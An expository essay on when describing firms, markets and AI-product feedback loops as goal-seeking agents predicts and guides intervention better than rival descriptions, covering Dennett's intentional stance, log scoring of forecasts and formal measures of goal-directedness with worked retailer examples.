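# Treating firms, markets and AI-product loops as agents: when agent-like explanations improve prediction and intervention

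## What it means to describe a firm or a market as an agent

People often explain what organisations and other large systems do by what those systems want and know, just as they explain one another. A newspaper reports that a company is after market share or that the markets took fright, and a doctor remarks that evolution has found a way round an antibiotic. These are agent descriptions, which predict what a system will do from a goal, the options open to the system and the information it responds to. A system can be described this way without having a mind. An agent description must, however, outperform the rival description, which is the best account of the same behaviour that ascribes no goal to the system. The rival may be a habit, a fixed rule, a physical mechanism or the separate choices of the system's members.

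Someone who says that a supermarket chain "is trying to drive out its rival" may be predicting that the chain will cut prices in the towns where the rival has shops, keep them low even at a loss, and raise them once the rival has gone. The speaker may also mean that the chain has a mind that wants the rival to fail. Or the speaker may want to blame the chain.

People seem to attribute some mental states to companies more readily than others. In Scientific American, the philosopher Joshua Knobe describes a study he and Jesse Prinz conducted on how people apply psychological words to organisations. According to a summary of his article in Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008), people are comfortable ascribing beliefs to corporations but uncomfortable ascribing emotions. Reuter's review of this research, *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, lists among the field's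 claims that we do not think entities like Microsoft feel regret. This is evidence about how people talk and think, and it doesn't settle what kind of thing a company is.

Whether a firm can be blamed is a further question. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, begins with a letter that Gregory Lee, then a Samsung chief executive, signed after the company recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone. The letter included the words "We are truly sorry", though Lee may have had no part in designing the phone, and the people who later sued took action against Samsung and not Lee. Whether a company can be sorry, or deserve a lawsuit in its own right, is important to lawyers and customers but matters very little for predicting whether Samsung will recall the next faulty phone. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treats moral agency as more demanding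 than acting on goals and beliefs, and List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, treats the consciousness of groups as a separate question.

A forecaster can leave both questions unanswered, because the forecast's accuracy depends only on whether the chain raises its prices after the competitor closes. One form of instrumentalism is the view that such predictive usefulness is enough to justify an agent description, with no claim about a mind.

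### Three stances

The standard account of this practice comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, roughly as a cook does in foreseeing what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This works only while the thing functions as designed, so predicting what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance again.

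The intentional stance goes further and treats the system as a rational agent. In Dennett's procedure, we first work out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We predict that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. We would therefore assume that the supermarket chain knows its own sales and the competitor's shelf prices, which anyone can read, but not the terms of the competitor's bank loan. We also start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revise this downward as the evidence requires.

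The intentional stance usually yields a short list of likely acts. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but only about half a dozen have any merit, and the stance identifies those. Dennett admits that it cannot predict a stock trader's exact trades, though it may support great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today. Forecasts about firms tend to be similarly precise. One can expect a price cut this spring without being able to predict its date or size.

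An obvious worry is that the method is too easy to apply. Dennett raises it with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, the intentional stance predicts that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett rules the lectern out because everyone already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, report a general version of the problem. In their mathematical framework, a system counts as behaving like an agent if its actions maximise the probability that some goal event happens at least once, in the environment the observer supposes it to believe in. Every system has such a reading, though it may be trivial. A trivial reading can arise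 when the goal will come about whatever the system does, because every action is then optimal.

Saying that the market fell on Tuesday because it wanted to is useful only if the explanation predicts something that the person giving it did not already know.

Dennett divides the question of why the intentional stance works into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is why a system behaves like an agent. Thermostats behave like simple agents because engineers designed them to, and people behave like rational ones because evolution shaped them to believe and want roughly what they should. The hard part is how the machinery inside produces the behaviour, which Dennett says we do not know in the case of people. We can still predict behaviour without knowing this, but we need a new argument for why each new kind of system should behave like an agent. Founders and managers set up a firm for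 a purpose, and it closes if it loses money for long enough, so it is reasonable to expect its behaviour to look goal-directed. Nobody set up the price of wheat to achieve anything, so we would need some other reason to expect the same of a market.

Dennett also argues that a complete physical account would not make the intentional one redundant. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they see only the movements, they miss that many other movements, by many other people, would have counted as the same order and had about the same effect on the market. A chain can likewise cut its prices by changing the shelf labels, printing vouchers or telephoning its store managers. A competitor's manager who wants to predict what comes next needs to recognize all of these as the same act, a price cut.

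### Patterns, noise and bits

Dennett later made the idea of a pattern more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991), which starts from six pictures, each a grid of ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to give five black bars. It then added a different amount of random noise to each picture. The bars are obvious in the picture with the least noise but have vanished in the one with the most, so the reader has to rely on Dennett's statement that the same program made it.

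Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. This message is the bit map, and it takes the same number of bits for any picture, even one made of random dots. A fairly clean picture can be sent in fewer bits with a message such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that the description saves no bits, so by this test the picture has no pattern.

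He points out that naming the pictures A to F and sending only the letter doesn't really shorten the description. A general system would need a name for every possible 900-dot picture, and names that can tell so many pictures apart are themselves 900 bits long. An agent description of a firm or market can fail in the same way. If an analyst attributes a new desire to the company each time it does something unexpected, the list of desires is as long as the list of actions it is meant to explain.

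On this account, a pattern can be real even if predictions based on it are sometimes wrong. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones bets on a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his predictions take more work but are wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both do better than chance and make money. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much an error costs and how much work the calculation takes. Astrology fails the same test because no one has got rich by betting on its patterns.

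Dennett ends *Real Patterns* by leaving the question of whether this is instrumentalism to anyone who finds the label illuminating. In *True Believers* he had claimed more than that the strategy is useful, holding that any system it predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) calls it unclear how far he is committed to realism and proposes a stricter criterion, on which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation of the system. McGregor and colleagues speak of "as-if" agency and stay neutral on whether true agency takes something more. List draws a realist conclusion about firms and states, a dispute that belongs with the objections to agent descriptions. An instrumentalist can use Dennett's tests without accepting his conclusion about believers, but can't treat the matter as one of taste, because, as Dennett insists, anyone is free to adopt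 the stance but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

For practical purposes, though, his bar is rather low, because beating the bit map only means doing better than someone who knows nothing. "This chain pursues profit" may easily beat the bit map and still predict worse than "this chain does what it did last year". The useful quantity is predictive gain, which is how much better the agent description predicts new behaviour than the rival description does. Measuring it requires a way to score forecasts.

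### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. For example, a forecast might give a probability of 0.8 that the chain will cut its prices next month and 0.2 that it won't. One month's result can't show that forecast to be right or wrong, because both outcomes had a probability above 0. Over many months, a good forecaster gives high probabilities to the things that happen.

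The log score measures this. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and take its natural logarithm. A forecaster who gave it probability 1 scores 0, the best possible, and everyone else scores below zero, in units called nats. Suppose that an agent description of the chain gives a price cut 0.8 every month, while a rival description based on habit gives it 0.6. These are invented numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

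| | One month, cut | One month, no cut | Ten months, eight cuts | Ten months, six cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent description (0.8) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −5.00 | −7.78 |
| Rival description (0.6) | −0.51 | −0.92 | −5.92 | −6.73 |
| Predictive gain | 0.29 | −0.69 | 0.92 | −1.05 |

With eight price cuts in ten months, the agent description scores 0.92 nats higher than the other description, or about 0.09 nats a month. With six cuts, it scores lower. The break-even point is a little above seven cuts, so with exactly seven the agent description's bolder forecast still scores slightly lower, even though a cut was the more likely outcome throughout and both descriptions predicted this. Counting correct predictions would have tied the two descriptions in every case.

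The score uses logarithms because the chance of a run of events is the product of the chances at each step, each worked out given what came before. Logarithms turn products into sums, so monthly scores can be added. The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the chance of a cut is p, and announces q, expects to score p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success makes up for it. Saying that a company "will never" do something amounts to giving it probability 0.

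The log score measures the same thing as Dennett's bits, and dividing a score in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits. The best code for a message uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event to which the description gave probability p, so a better score means a shorter message. Suppose 90 of the 900 dots in one of his grids depart from the bar pattern. A forecaster who gives every dot a probability of one half needs 900 bits, the same as the bit map. One who gives the bar pattern a probability of 0.9 at every dot needs about 0.15 bits for each of the 810 dots that fit and 3.32 for each of the 90 that don't, or about 422 in all. Listing the 90 exceptions one by one, at nearly ten bits each, would take almost as many bits as the bit map, so it matters how the noise is encoded.

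### Goal, options, information, competence

List defines an intentional agent as a system with states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For forecasting, it helps to describe the system instead by its goal, its options, the information it responds to, and its competence at choosing among those options given that information. How much each of these matters to the forecast varies greatly between systems.

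A thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described as an agent whose goal is a room at that temperature and whose options are turning the boiler on or off. Its information matters because it responds to the temperature at the sensor, so the room will go cold if someone puts a lamp next to it. Its competence hardly matters. But someone who knows only that the switch closes when the sensor reads below 20 can predict all of this just as well, including the lamp's effect, so the agent description doesn't improve prediction. Dennett calls the agent talk a handy crutch for people who don't know the mechanism.

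The proportions change with a chess program. If it has 30 legal moves, a forecaster who knows only the options can give each one a probability of 1/30, which scores −3.40 for any move. Adding the goal of winning doesn't help until the forecaster also assumes some competence, because a program with that goal and no competence could play any move. A forecaster who assumes both might spread a probability of 0.9 evenly over the six sensible moves and 0.1 over the rest. If the program then plays a sensible move, the score is −1.90, a gain of 1.5 nats. If it blunders, the score is about −5.5, which is worse than −3.40 because the forecaster assumed too much competence. Information adds almost nothing because both sides see the whole board. A finer estimate of competence can add a lot. If the program looks only three moves ahead, the forecaster can predict which traps it will fall into. The rival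 description is the program's code, which would predict better still if anyone could follow it by hand.

For the supermarket chain, all four parts are open. The goal might be profit, market share or survival, and each could call for different prices. The options depend on cash, the law and how many shops the chain can restock in a week. Information is spread across offices, so a regional manager may know of a new competitor months before head office does. Competence may amount to a pricing committee that meets four times a year, in which case we should predict a sound response that comes a quarter late. Specifying any of these parts from evidence rules out some behaviour. If a part is left unspecified, a failed forecast can always be explained away by saying that the chain had a different goal or hadn't heard the news.

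The agent description is still likely to help more with the chain than with the thermostat, because the chain has many ways to reach the same result. Dennett imagines giving a thermostat eyes and ears, a choice of fuels and the ability to buy from the cheapest dealer. He argues that the more ways it has of learning about the room and warming it, the harder it becomes to read its states as being about anything else. A similar point holds for prediction. When a system has many routes to one result, a rival description needs a separate rule for each route, while the agent description needs only the result and a list of routes.

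### Prediction without control

Suppose the chain has kept its prices 5 per cent below the competitor's for two years. One analyst thinks it wants to drive the competitor out, and another thinks it is following a 5 per cent rule. They will forecast nearly the same price every month and get nearly the same log scores, and more months like these will not show which of them is right. Then a regulator forbids selling below cost. If the chain was only following a rule, it will stop cutting prices at cost and do nothing more. If it was trying to drive the competitor out, we should expect it to try other means, such as exclusive contracts with suppliers or leases on the sites the competitor needs. The regulator could not have learned from two years of accurate price forecasts which analyst to trust about the effect of the ban.

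An agent description can predict a firm's behavior well and still mislead someone who wants to change it. Suppose a chain appears to be cutting prices to drive out a competitor, but its regional managers are each cutting prices to earn a bonus that head office pays on sales volume. The description "it wants the competitor gone" would predict the cuts very well. But it would lead a regulator to target a strategy that nobody has, when changing the bonus scheme would end the cuts. An agent description that predicts well under existing conditions may be tracking something that an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the system or its surroundings, will remove or leave untouched.

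Dennett holds that whoever finds a predictive pattern of the intentional kind has also found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and changes in what passers-by can read in it predict the crowd better than changes in its lettering. The example is a good one because somebody can vary the sign. But the general claim seems too quick, at least for patterns that people have only observed. A falling barometer predicts rain, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent it. Some of Dennett's other examples do involve interventions. Hunters design better traps by asking what an animal knows and wants, and an electrician protected a water pump from lightning by giving the lightning what he called a better way to ground. In these cases the agent description helped people intervene successfully, which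 is a harder test than forecasting.

The systems that people describe as agents differ in how well they meet either test. Firms are most like the people for whom the stance works best, since they have owners, managers and budgets, and an analyst can look for a goal in the minutes of their meetings. A market consists of many buyers and sellers whose trades together set a price, so people may ascribe a goal to the whole that no participant shares. Natural selection, the process in which heritable variants that survive and reproduce better become more common, has no foresight, yet a doctor who asks what would benefit a bacterium can often guess how resistance will arise. In a product loop, users respond to an AI product, and its maker measures the responses and uses the measurements to decide how to change the product. The loop as a whole may move steadily towards a result that neither the users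 nor the maker's staff intended.

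## Testing whether the agent description predicts better

To test an agent description, an analyst compares its predictions with those of a rival description, using behaviour that wasn't used to write either one. The analyst defines the system's boundary, states its goal, writes the strongest rival description, turns both descriptions into probability forecasts, scores the forecasts on the new data, and penalises each description for its complexity. The order matters because an analyst who makes any of these choices after seeing the results can make them in a way that favours a preferred description.

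A hypothetical retailer decides whether to match each price cut by a competitor. One analyst says the retailer maximises quarterly profit. Another says it repeats whatever it did in the same situation a year earlier. The two analysts will compete to predict the next 100 of these decisions.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

Without restrictions of this kind, no behaviour could count against the agent description. Suppose the first analyst gives the retailer a utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number) that is zero for every outcome. Every decision is then optimal, as in the trivial readings that McGregor and colleagues describe. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a goal from behaviour. Any constant utility function is consistent with any system whose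 outputs we can read as decisions.

The constant utility function predicts no better than a coin toss when the analyst has to give probabilities. Because it rates all outcomes as equally good, the analyst has no reason to expect one decision more than the other and must give each a probability of one half, which yields a log score of −0.69 per decision.

The analyst can also cheat in a way that is harder to catch, by assigning a utility of 1 to the retailer doing exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. This goal fits the record perfectly, like the desire that Dennett invented for his lectern. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and so can pass for a device with that goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that any measure of goal-directedness needs protection against goals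 tailored to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. They mention that the analyst can define the goal over the things the system affects, leaving out its own actions, or can penalise complicated utility functions. So the retailer's goal may mention profit or market share, but not "matching the cut on milk in March".

Saying that the retailer's goal is to do what it did last year only adds the word "goal" to the habit description. It would therefore predict new decisions quite well, but no better than the habit description does.

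### Drawing the boundary

The analyst first has to settle whether the retailer's decisions are those of head office alone or also include those of the franchised shops, or of the suppliers who pay for some of the promotions. For Abel and colleagues, this is one of four choices that make up a "reference frame". The others are which variables to use in deciding where an action originates, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it. They argue that all four choices are arbitrary and that any judgement about a system's agency is relative to them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

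They also suggest that analysts might choose a frame by its predictive power. That seems right, but analysts can't put off the choice until they have the scores, because log scores are comparable only when both descriptions forecast the same events. For example, the score for a description of 100 decisions at head office can't be compared with the score for a description of 4,000 decisions in the shops.

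When the agent's boundary is drawn badly, the failed forecasts cluster. If suppliers decide when half the promotions happen, the failures will cluster around the suppliers' campaigns, and someone with the suppliers' calendar will predict better than both analysts. If the boundary includes franchisees who set their own prices, the failures will cluster by owner. The worst case is a boundary that moves during the test, as when an analyst excludes a shop for being a franchise only after its forecast has failed. This has likely happened if most of the excluded decisions are ones the analyst predicted wrongly.

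A computer can search for the boundary in unlabelled data, without anyone deciding in advance which variables belong together. One approach groups variables whose values carry information about one another, then checks whether each group has a Markov blanket, which is a set of inputs and outputs between the inside and the outside. Once you know their values, looking at the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. Real boundaries leak, so the check allows the inside to carry a little extra information about the outside. If the groups fail, the program makes fewer, larger groups and tries again.

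So far this has worked, and only partly, on simulations of a few simple machines. When the machines shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one. It also treated machines that did the same thing at the same time as a single agent, and would do the same with separate solar panels responding to the same sun. It misplaced variables that seldom changed, and an unmeasured common cause could hide a boundary altogether. Nobody has yet used the method to find an agent in real-world data. Firms look like a hard case because two chains that compete for the same customers interact constantly, and twenty branches that follow one price list all do the same thing. For the retailer, an analyst would do better to start with whoever can approve a price and then check where the predictions fail.

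### Naming the goal and writing the rival

The analyst should write down the goal before seeing any of the 100 decisions, in enough detail to rank the two options each time. "Maximises quarterly profit" requires estimating the quarter's profit with and without matching the cut, using only what the retailer could have known. "Seeks long-term success" cannot rank the options, because either could serve it. Having two colleagues apply the goal separately can reveal whether it is too loose. If their forecasts differ, they are using their own judgement to fill in what the goal leaves out.

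An analyst who names the goal after seeing the decisions can explain away every miss. The resulting description will fit those decisions very well but predict new ones no better than the rival description does.

The rival needs as much effort as the agent description, and access to the same information. For the retailer, candidates include "repeats last year's response", "matches any cut above 10 per cent", "copies the market leader" and a statistical model of what each regional manager tends to do. A weak rival makes any goal look predictive, and the apparent gain then shrinks every time somebody improves the rival. Since nobody can prove that a better rival doesn't exist, the predictive gain is always provisional. The best safeguard is probably to have the rival written by someone who wants it to predict better than the agent description.

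### Probabilities, new data and the charge for complexity

"Maximises quarterly profit" predicts one option with certainty, so a single miss would score minus infinity. To avoid this, the analyst has to add an estimate of the retailer's competence. If in earlier years the retailer chose the more profitable option 80 per cent of the time and repeated the previous year's response 85 per cent of the time, the analyst who assumes profit-seeking gives the more profitable option a probability of 0.8 at each new decision, and the analyst who assumes repetition gives the previous response 0.85. Analysts tend to set these probabilities too high, so events they forecast at 95 per cent may happen only 80 per cent of the time.

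New data means decisions that played no part in choosing the goal, the rival or the percentages. The decisions also have to be separate. If a retailer's head office makes ten choices and applies each in ten towns, a spreadsheet will show 100 rows but only ten decisions. When rows from the same week nearly always agree, they may come from the same decision.

The complexity penalty guards against descriptions that gain exceptions to fit the data. "Maximises quarterly profit, except in December and except on milk" will fit old decisions better than the plain version, partly by luck. The penalty can be set by length, at 0.693 nats for each bit needed to write the description down. It can also be set by counting the alternatives. If the analyst tried fifty goals and kept the best, each started with a fiftieth of the weight, and the winner's penalty should be ln 50, or 3.9 nats. When descriptions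 are scored on data that are really new, part of the penalty is automatic, because lucky exceptions don't recur. The penalty matters most when data are scarce and the same decisions must be used both to choose a description and to score it.

It is easy to count background data against only one description. Both analysts had last year's 100 responses before the test began, so the habit description's length includes only the rule that uses them. Listing the responses would add 100 bits (69 nats), enough to make the habit description lose the comparison. By the same reasoning, the profit description's length doesn't include the retailer's accounts.

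### The retailer's 100 decisions

Suppose that on the new decisions the profit description is right 80 times and the habit description 85 times:

| | Right | Log score per decision | Log score for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises quarterly profit | 80 | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 | −50.0 |
| Repeats last year's response | 85 | 0.85 ln 0.85 + 0.15 ln 0.15 = −0.42 | −42.3 |
| Coin toss | 50 (expected) | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | −69.3 |

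The habit description scores about 7.8 nats higher than the agent description. If the two started at even odds, Bayes' rule now favors habit by e^7.8, or roughly 2,400 to 1. The complexity penalties are about the same for both descriptions, so they don't change the result.

Those are the odds that one description rather than the other produced the decisions. They hold only if one of them did, its hit rate is exactly as stated, and each decision is independent of the others. If the 100 rows were ten decisions copied across ten towns, the lead would fall to about 0.8 nats and the odds to about 2 to 1.

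The assumption that one description is the whole truth can also fail, and the analysts can check it. Suppose both descriptions were right on 70 decisions and both were wrong on 5. Only the 25 decisions where they disagreed help compare them, and habit got 15 of those right and profit 10. The retailer should have sided with habit in only about 5 of the 25 if profit were the whole truth, and in about 21 if habit were. The actual count of 15 isn't close to either. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives 15 or more heads about one time in five, so the result is much weaker evidence about which description will forecast better next year than 2,400 to 1 suggests.

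The same breakdown shows that the losing description is still useful, because someone who already knows the retailer's habits would forecast better by also asking what was profitable. Suppose a third analyst combines the two descriptions, giving 0.93 to the predicted option when they agree and 0.6 to the habitual one when they don't. This analyst would score about −35.2, beating habit alone by 7 nats. The percentages come from the same 100 decisions, so this somewhat overstates the combination's advantage.

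### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a general procedure. They describe a "device" directly, by which outputs follow which inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Each side consists of many candidate descriptions averaged together with weights, so that nobody has to bet on a single goal or a single rule. If G is the probability that the averaged agents gave to the observed actions, and D is the probability that the averaged devices gave to them, then from even odds:

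P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

The retailer's 2,400 to 1 is this formula with one candidate on each side.

They use three examples from Dennett to show what they expect from the test. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than saying it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The third example is a part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system can react mechanically at every step and still be easier to describe as an agent.

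For the experiments, they built a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and steered a triangle around it one square at a time. The agent description had four candidate goals, one for each balloon. An agent makes one of the best moves towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They averaged over all values of ε, so they did not need to know beforehand how competent the triangle was. (Doing the same for the retailer would lower each description's score by a little over 2 nats and leave the habit description 7.7 nats ahead.) In the device description, each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved, which gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules.

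The log scores, in nats, were as follows:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | −64.5 | −30.3 |
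| Moved at random for 100 steps | −141.6 | −144.1 |

The agent description predicted better even though the triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon, because the balloon was hard enough to reach that getting there at all was informative. This result is encouraging for anyone who studies firms.

The wall-follower's score shows that the triangle wasn't seeking a balloon, but it doesn't show that no goal would describe the triangle's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", and that the behaviour no longer seems agent-like once we see how simple a rule produces it. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals on the agent side, so that description wasn't tested.

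When the triangle changed balloons halfway, an agent model with one fixed goal scored −92.1, worse than the device. An agent model whose goal can change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, scored best, at −30.3. Similarly, if a company gets a new chief executive and a new strategy, an analyst who assumes it has only one goal for the decade might conclude that it isn't an agent. Allowing for changes lowers the score by up to ln(t + 1) nats if the goal never changes. Because the model treats changes as improbable, the analyst can't use one to explain every wrong prediction.

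The random walk shows most clearly that the formula only ranks the descriptions the analyst put in, so one will rank highest even when all of them are bad. The formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, yet assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored −138.6, better than both descriptions. That is why the table for the retailer includes a line for the coin toss.

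How to penalize complexity is less settled than the table suggests. In the most general version, Orseau and colleagues let a device be any computer program and halve its weight for each extra bit of length. Because a program can contain a planner and a goal, describing an agent as a device never adds more than the length of the planner, however long the agent is observed. They also consider penalizing computing time, which would add a large penalty for running the planner. The agent description has no such penalty for planning, so it may then be favored for almost every system, and they suggest doubling the penalty on goals to compensate. No fact about the system establishes that doubling is the right amount. The experiments avoid the problem by using small, fixed sets of candidates, and Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the method has been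 tested only in small gridworlds.

### Measuring a goal against random choice

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, captures how much a goal helps predict a system's behaviour, whereas the device comparison is used to judge which kind of description is likelier. For a given utility function, they consider every level of success the system could reach and take the most random behaviour that reaches each level. This assumes as little as possible beyond the system pursuing the goal with some degree of competence. In a single decision, this "softly optimal" behaviour gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β represents rationality. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain to be chosen. The measure is the log score of the softly optimal behaviour that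 predicts best, minus the log score of random choice.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese either to its left or to its right. It sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so a softly optimal mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The expected log score is highest when the forecast probability equals the true one, so we set this expression to 0.8. That gives e^(2β) = 4, and β = ln 2. The expected log score is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, which is −0.50. A forecast of random choice scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the difference is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, the best β is infinite, the forecast is certain and correct, and the measure reaches 0.69 nats, its maximum with two options.

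Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change any of this, because the best β halves. A goal that the system can't affect always scores zero. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they want to know how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident.

They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows by ten columns in which the system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step wind has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the system one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal square is worth +10, the cliff squares −10 and every other square −1.

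In one experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the goal-directedness of the best possible behaviour each time. Measured against the true reward, it fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. They interpreted the fall as a loss of evidence, because success reveals less about whether a system was aiming for it when there are more ways to succeed. By the same logic, an analyst learns little about a retailer's goals from its staying solvent in a boom. When the researchers used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function, goal-directedness stayed between 32 and 36 nats at every goal size. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

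In the other experiment they mixed random moves into good behaviour. With one move in ten random, goal-directedness towards the true reward fell from 37.8 to 2.4 nats, and with half of them random it was 0.2. The first drop is surprisingly steep for so small a change. A likely reason is that a softly optimal system rarely makes serious mistakes, while a random move is as likely to take the system off the cliff as to waste a turn. If so, the low score partly reflects a wrong model of the errors. The fitted utility function, which could adjust to the errors, still gave 26.1. Describing a firm as an agent raises a similar question about whether it errs mostly where little is at stake or just as often on big decisions.

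The measure's main weakness for deciding whether to use an agent description is that it compares the description with random choice, which is a poor rival. The retailer also has two options at each decision, and the profit description also predicts its choice 80 per cent of the time. If the same profit is at stake each time, the retailer's goal-directedness towards profit is 0.19 nats per decision, the same as the mouse's. Over 100 decisions that comes to 19.3 nats, or more than 200 million to 1 against chance. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the retailer maximises profit, and would forecast its decisions less accurately than someone who looked up what it did last year. Subtracting the strongest rival's score instead of random choice's fixes this. The difference can then be negative, and for the retailer it is −0.08 nats per decision.

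MacDermott and colleagues also note that, to use the measure, an analyst must be able to try out different behaviours in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. For a retailer, the analyst needs a believable model of what profit would have been if the retailer had chosen otherwise. They add that the score depends on which variables the analyst thought to measure. A retailer pursuing something nobody recorded will look aimless, so a low score doesn't show that it has no goal.

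### Whether the result is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Much of their case concerns the mouse example, and some of it is not very strong. If the cheese is removed, they write, every route is as good as every other, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that pursues the cheese perfectly. The measure gives that mouse a zero, but they object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes every possible behaviour equally goal-directed towards the cheese. However, a zero means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance, which is a sensible result when there is no cheese in the box. They describe such problems as technical and easy to address.

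Their point about granularity is much harder to answer. They ask how an observer could tell a goal defined by a list of conditions from a goal with one more condition on the list. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just the protein in it, and it might or might not settle for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Similarly, the retailer's goal could be this quarter's profit, profit as the directors' bonus scheme counts it, or profit provided that no newspaper complains. These goals would lead to different choices in only a few decisions, perhaps in none of the 100. A theorem from MacDermott and colleagues shows a related difficulty. If a system's decisions affect some result only through an intermediate one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. A retailer whose pricing affected profit only through market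 share would look at least as goal-directed towards market share as towards profit, even if its directors cared only about profit.

They also consider two mice in the grid, each able to watch the other, so that the best move for one depends on what the other will do. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Calculating what rational mice would do then requires game theory, and the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Competing retailers face the same problem. An analyst can avoid most of the calculation by treating the competitor's observed prices as information that the retailer responds to, but the forecast may fail if the competitor starts to respond differently.

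Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. Xu and Rivera, whose work they criticise, had some success with a different method. They define a policy's goal-directedness as how likely the policy would be if someone picked a reward function at random and solved for it, divided by how likely it would be if someone picked the policy itself at random. In language models, they trained a classifier on internal activations to separate models that had learned from a few scattered words of each text from models that had learned from all the words. Its preliminary accuracy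 was above 70 per cent on one of the two kinds. Rajcic and Søgaard's result doesn't refute this one, because they used raw weights rather than activations, but telling two kinds of training apart still falls short of finding a goal.

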